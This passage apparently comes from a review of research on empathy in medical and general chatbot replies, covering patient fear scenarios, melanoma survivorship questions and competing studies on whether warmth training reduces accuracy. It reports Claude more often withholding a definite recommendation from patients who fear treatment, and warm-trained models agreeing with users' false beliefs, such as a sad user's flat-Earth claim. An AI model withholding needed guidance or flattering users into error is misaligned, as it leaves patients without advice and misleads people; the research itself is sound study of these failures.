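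The patient's fear of treatment had a clearer effect on Claude's willingness to commit itself. Claude gave no definite recommendation in 13 cases when the patient feared treatment, compared with 4 when the patient was neutral. Narayan and colleagues see this as a failure to guide patients when they most need it. Caution is defensible because specialists themselves weigh the decision so carefully, but that does not explain the increase, since the decision was just as difficult for the neutral patient.

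Gemini's replies to patients who feared waiting combined the most empathy with the most confident wording. When it gave these patients a definite answer, its recommendation matched the specialists' decision to treat or observe about 75% of the time. The rate was almost the same for patients who feared treatment, although Gemini showed them much less empathy. A patient might reasonably, but wrongly, take the warmth and confidence as signs of better advice.

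### Questions from young people with melanoma

In *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses to the Survivorship Needs*, Jafarnia, Haff and colleagues (2026) asked whether chatbots respond differently to different concerns about one illness. They wrote a question about each of the five most common unmet needs of young people in treatment for advanced melanoma, a skin cancer. Between April and August 2025, they put each question to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini five times, which gave 75 replies. Two medical students rated the replies for empathy with the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale, scoring each of its statements out of ten.

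The chatbots' replies were most emotionally responsive when the question was about fear of the cancer spreading, with ChatGPT averaging 7.5. ChatGPT averaged 3.7 on the question about hormone changes. Across the three chatbots, the average was lowest for the question about long-term side effects. Only the question about fear mentioned an emotion, so the chatbots seem to have responded to stated feelings.

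Under the Empathy Applicability Framework, though, serious illness alone can call for an emotional reaction. All five questions came from a young person with metastatic cancer. Someone in that position asking about side effects that may last for decades is probably worried. By this standard, the drop in warmth on the plainly worded questions was a failure to detect implied distress, the opposite of GPT-4o's tendency to infer distress from minor discomfort.

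The results warrant caution because the published empathy scores for Copilot and Gemini, including the standard deviations, are identical to two decimal places on four of the five questions, which suggests a copying error. The pattern also depends mainly on ChatGPT's scores, and the team reports no measure of agreement between the two students.

A reply can also fail to fit a patient in ways an empathy score wouldn't reflect. Some replies about hormones correctly named adrenal insufficiency as a possible effect of treatment but didn't mention that it can cause tiredness or dizziness, so the patient wouldn't have learned how to recognise it.

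### Does warmth make models less accurate?

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites OpenAI's stated aim of "empathetic" and "engaging" models and Anthropic's of a "warm relationship" with users. These aims don't show how well a model answers someone in distress. The paper also cites an update that OpenAI withdrew because it had made ChatGPT more sycophantic.

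In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether warmth itself causes such problems. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations on many subjects. They told it to validate feelings, reassure and encourage, which the taxonomies count as empathy, while preserving every fact. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

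| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these averages. In the paper's main example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The warm model's reply expresses sympathy and agrees with the user, while the original model's reply politely corrects them. A coder looking for empathic moves would probably give the warm reply some credit for its sympathy, although the user needed the correction.

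To check whether extra training alone damages a model, the team trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so the training process alone doesn't seem to explain the warm models' losses. The warm models also kept most of their mathematical ability and still refused harmful requests. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of training it, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

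*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* disputes the conclusion. Its team trained three models on about 15,900 conversations from the same public source, once with the original replies and once with warm versions. Training on the original replies harmed the models as much as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. On a test of common misconceptions, a Llama model's accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.65 after training on either set. The team attributes the declines to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests.

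The two results conflict less than they seem to. The second team used about ten times as many conversations and included smaller models, which Ibrahim and colleagues also found more fragile. Its neutral replies came straight from an old version of ChatGPT, while GPT-4o had rewritten the cold ones. Training on outdated answers could lower accuracy regardless of tone.

The second team's next experiment supports part of the original concern. The team trained the models on 4,803 examples that were more like the tests. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, replies were warm for emotional support, professional for medical questions, and firm for people seeking agreement. The table shows scores on a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure.

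| Model | Before training | Warm everywhere | Tone matched to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Uniform warmth gave the lowest score for all three models. Tone may not be the only cause, because a model told to be firm might also write different content, and the experiment had no neutral-tone version. But the results fit the claim that warmth does the most harm when a model applies it to everything, which is narrower than the claim in either paper's title.

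Instructions that limit warmth to emotional content can help without any training. GPT-4o mini answered 73% of general knowledge questions correctly with a minimal prompt and 62% when told to be warm throughout. It did best when told to be warm about feelings and direct about facts. But with every prompt, GPT-4o mini sided with the user on at least 89% of questions designed to tempt a model into doing so, and Llama on at least 77%.
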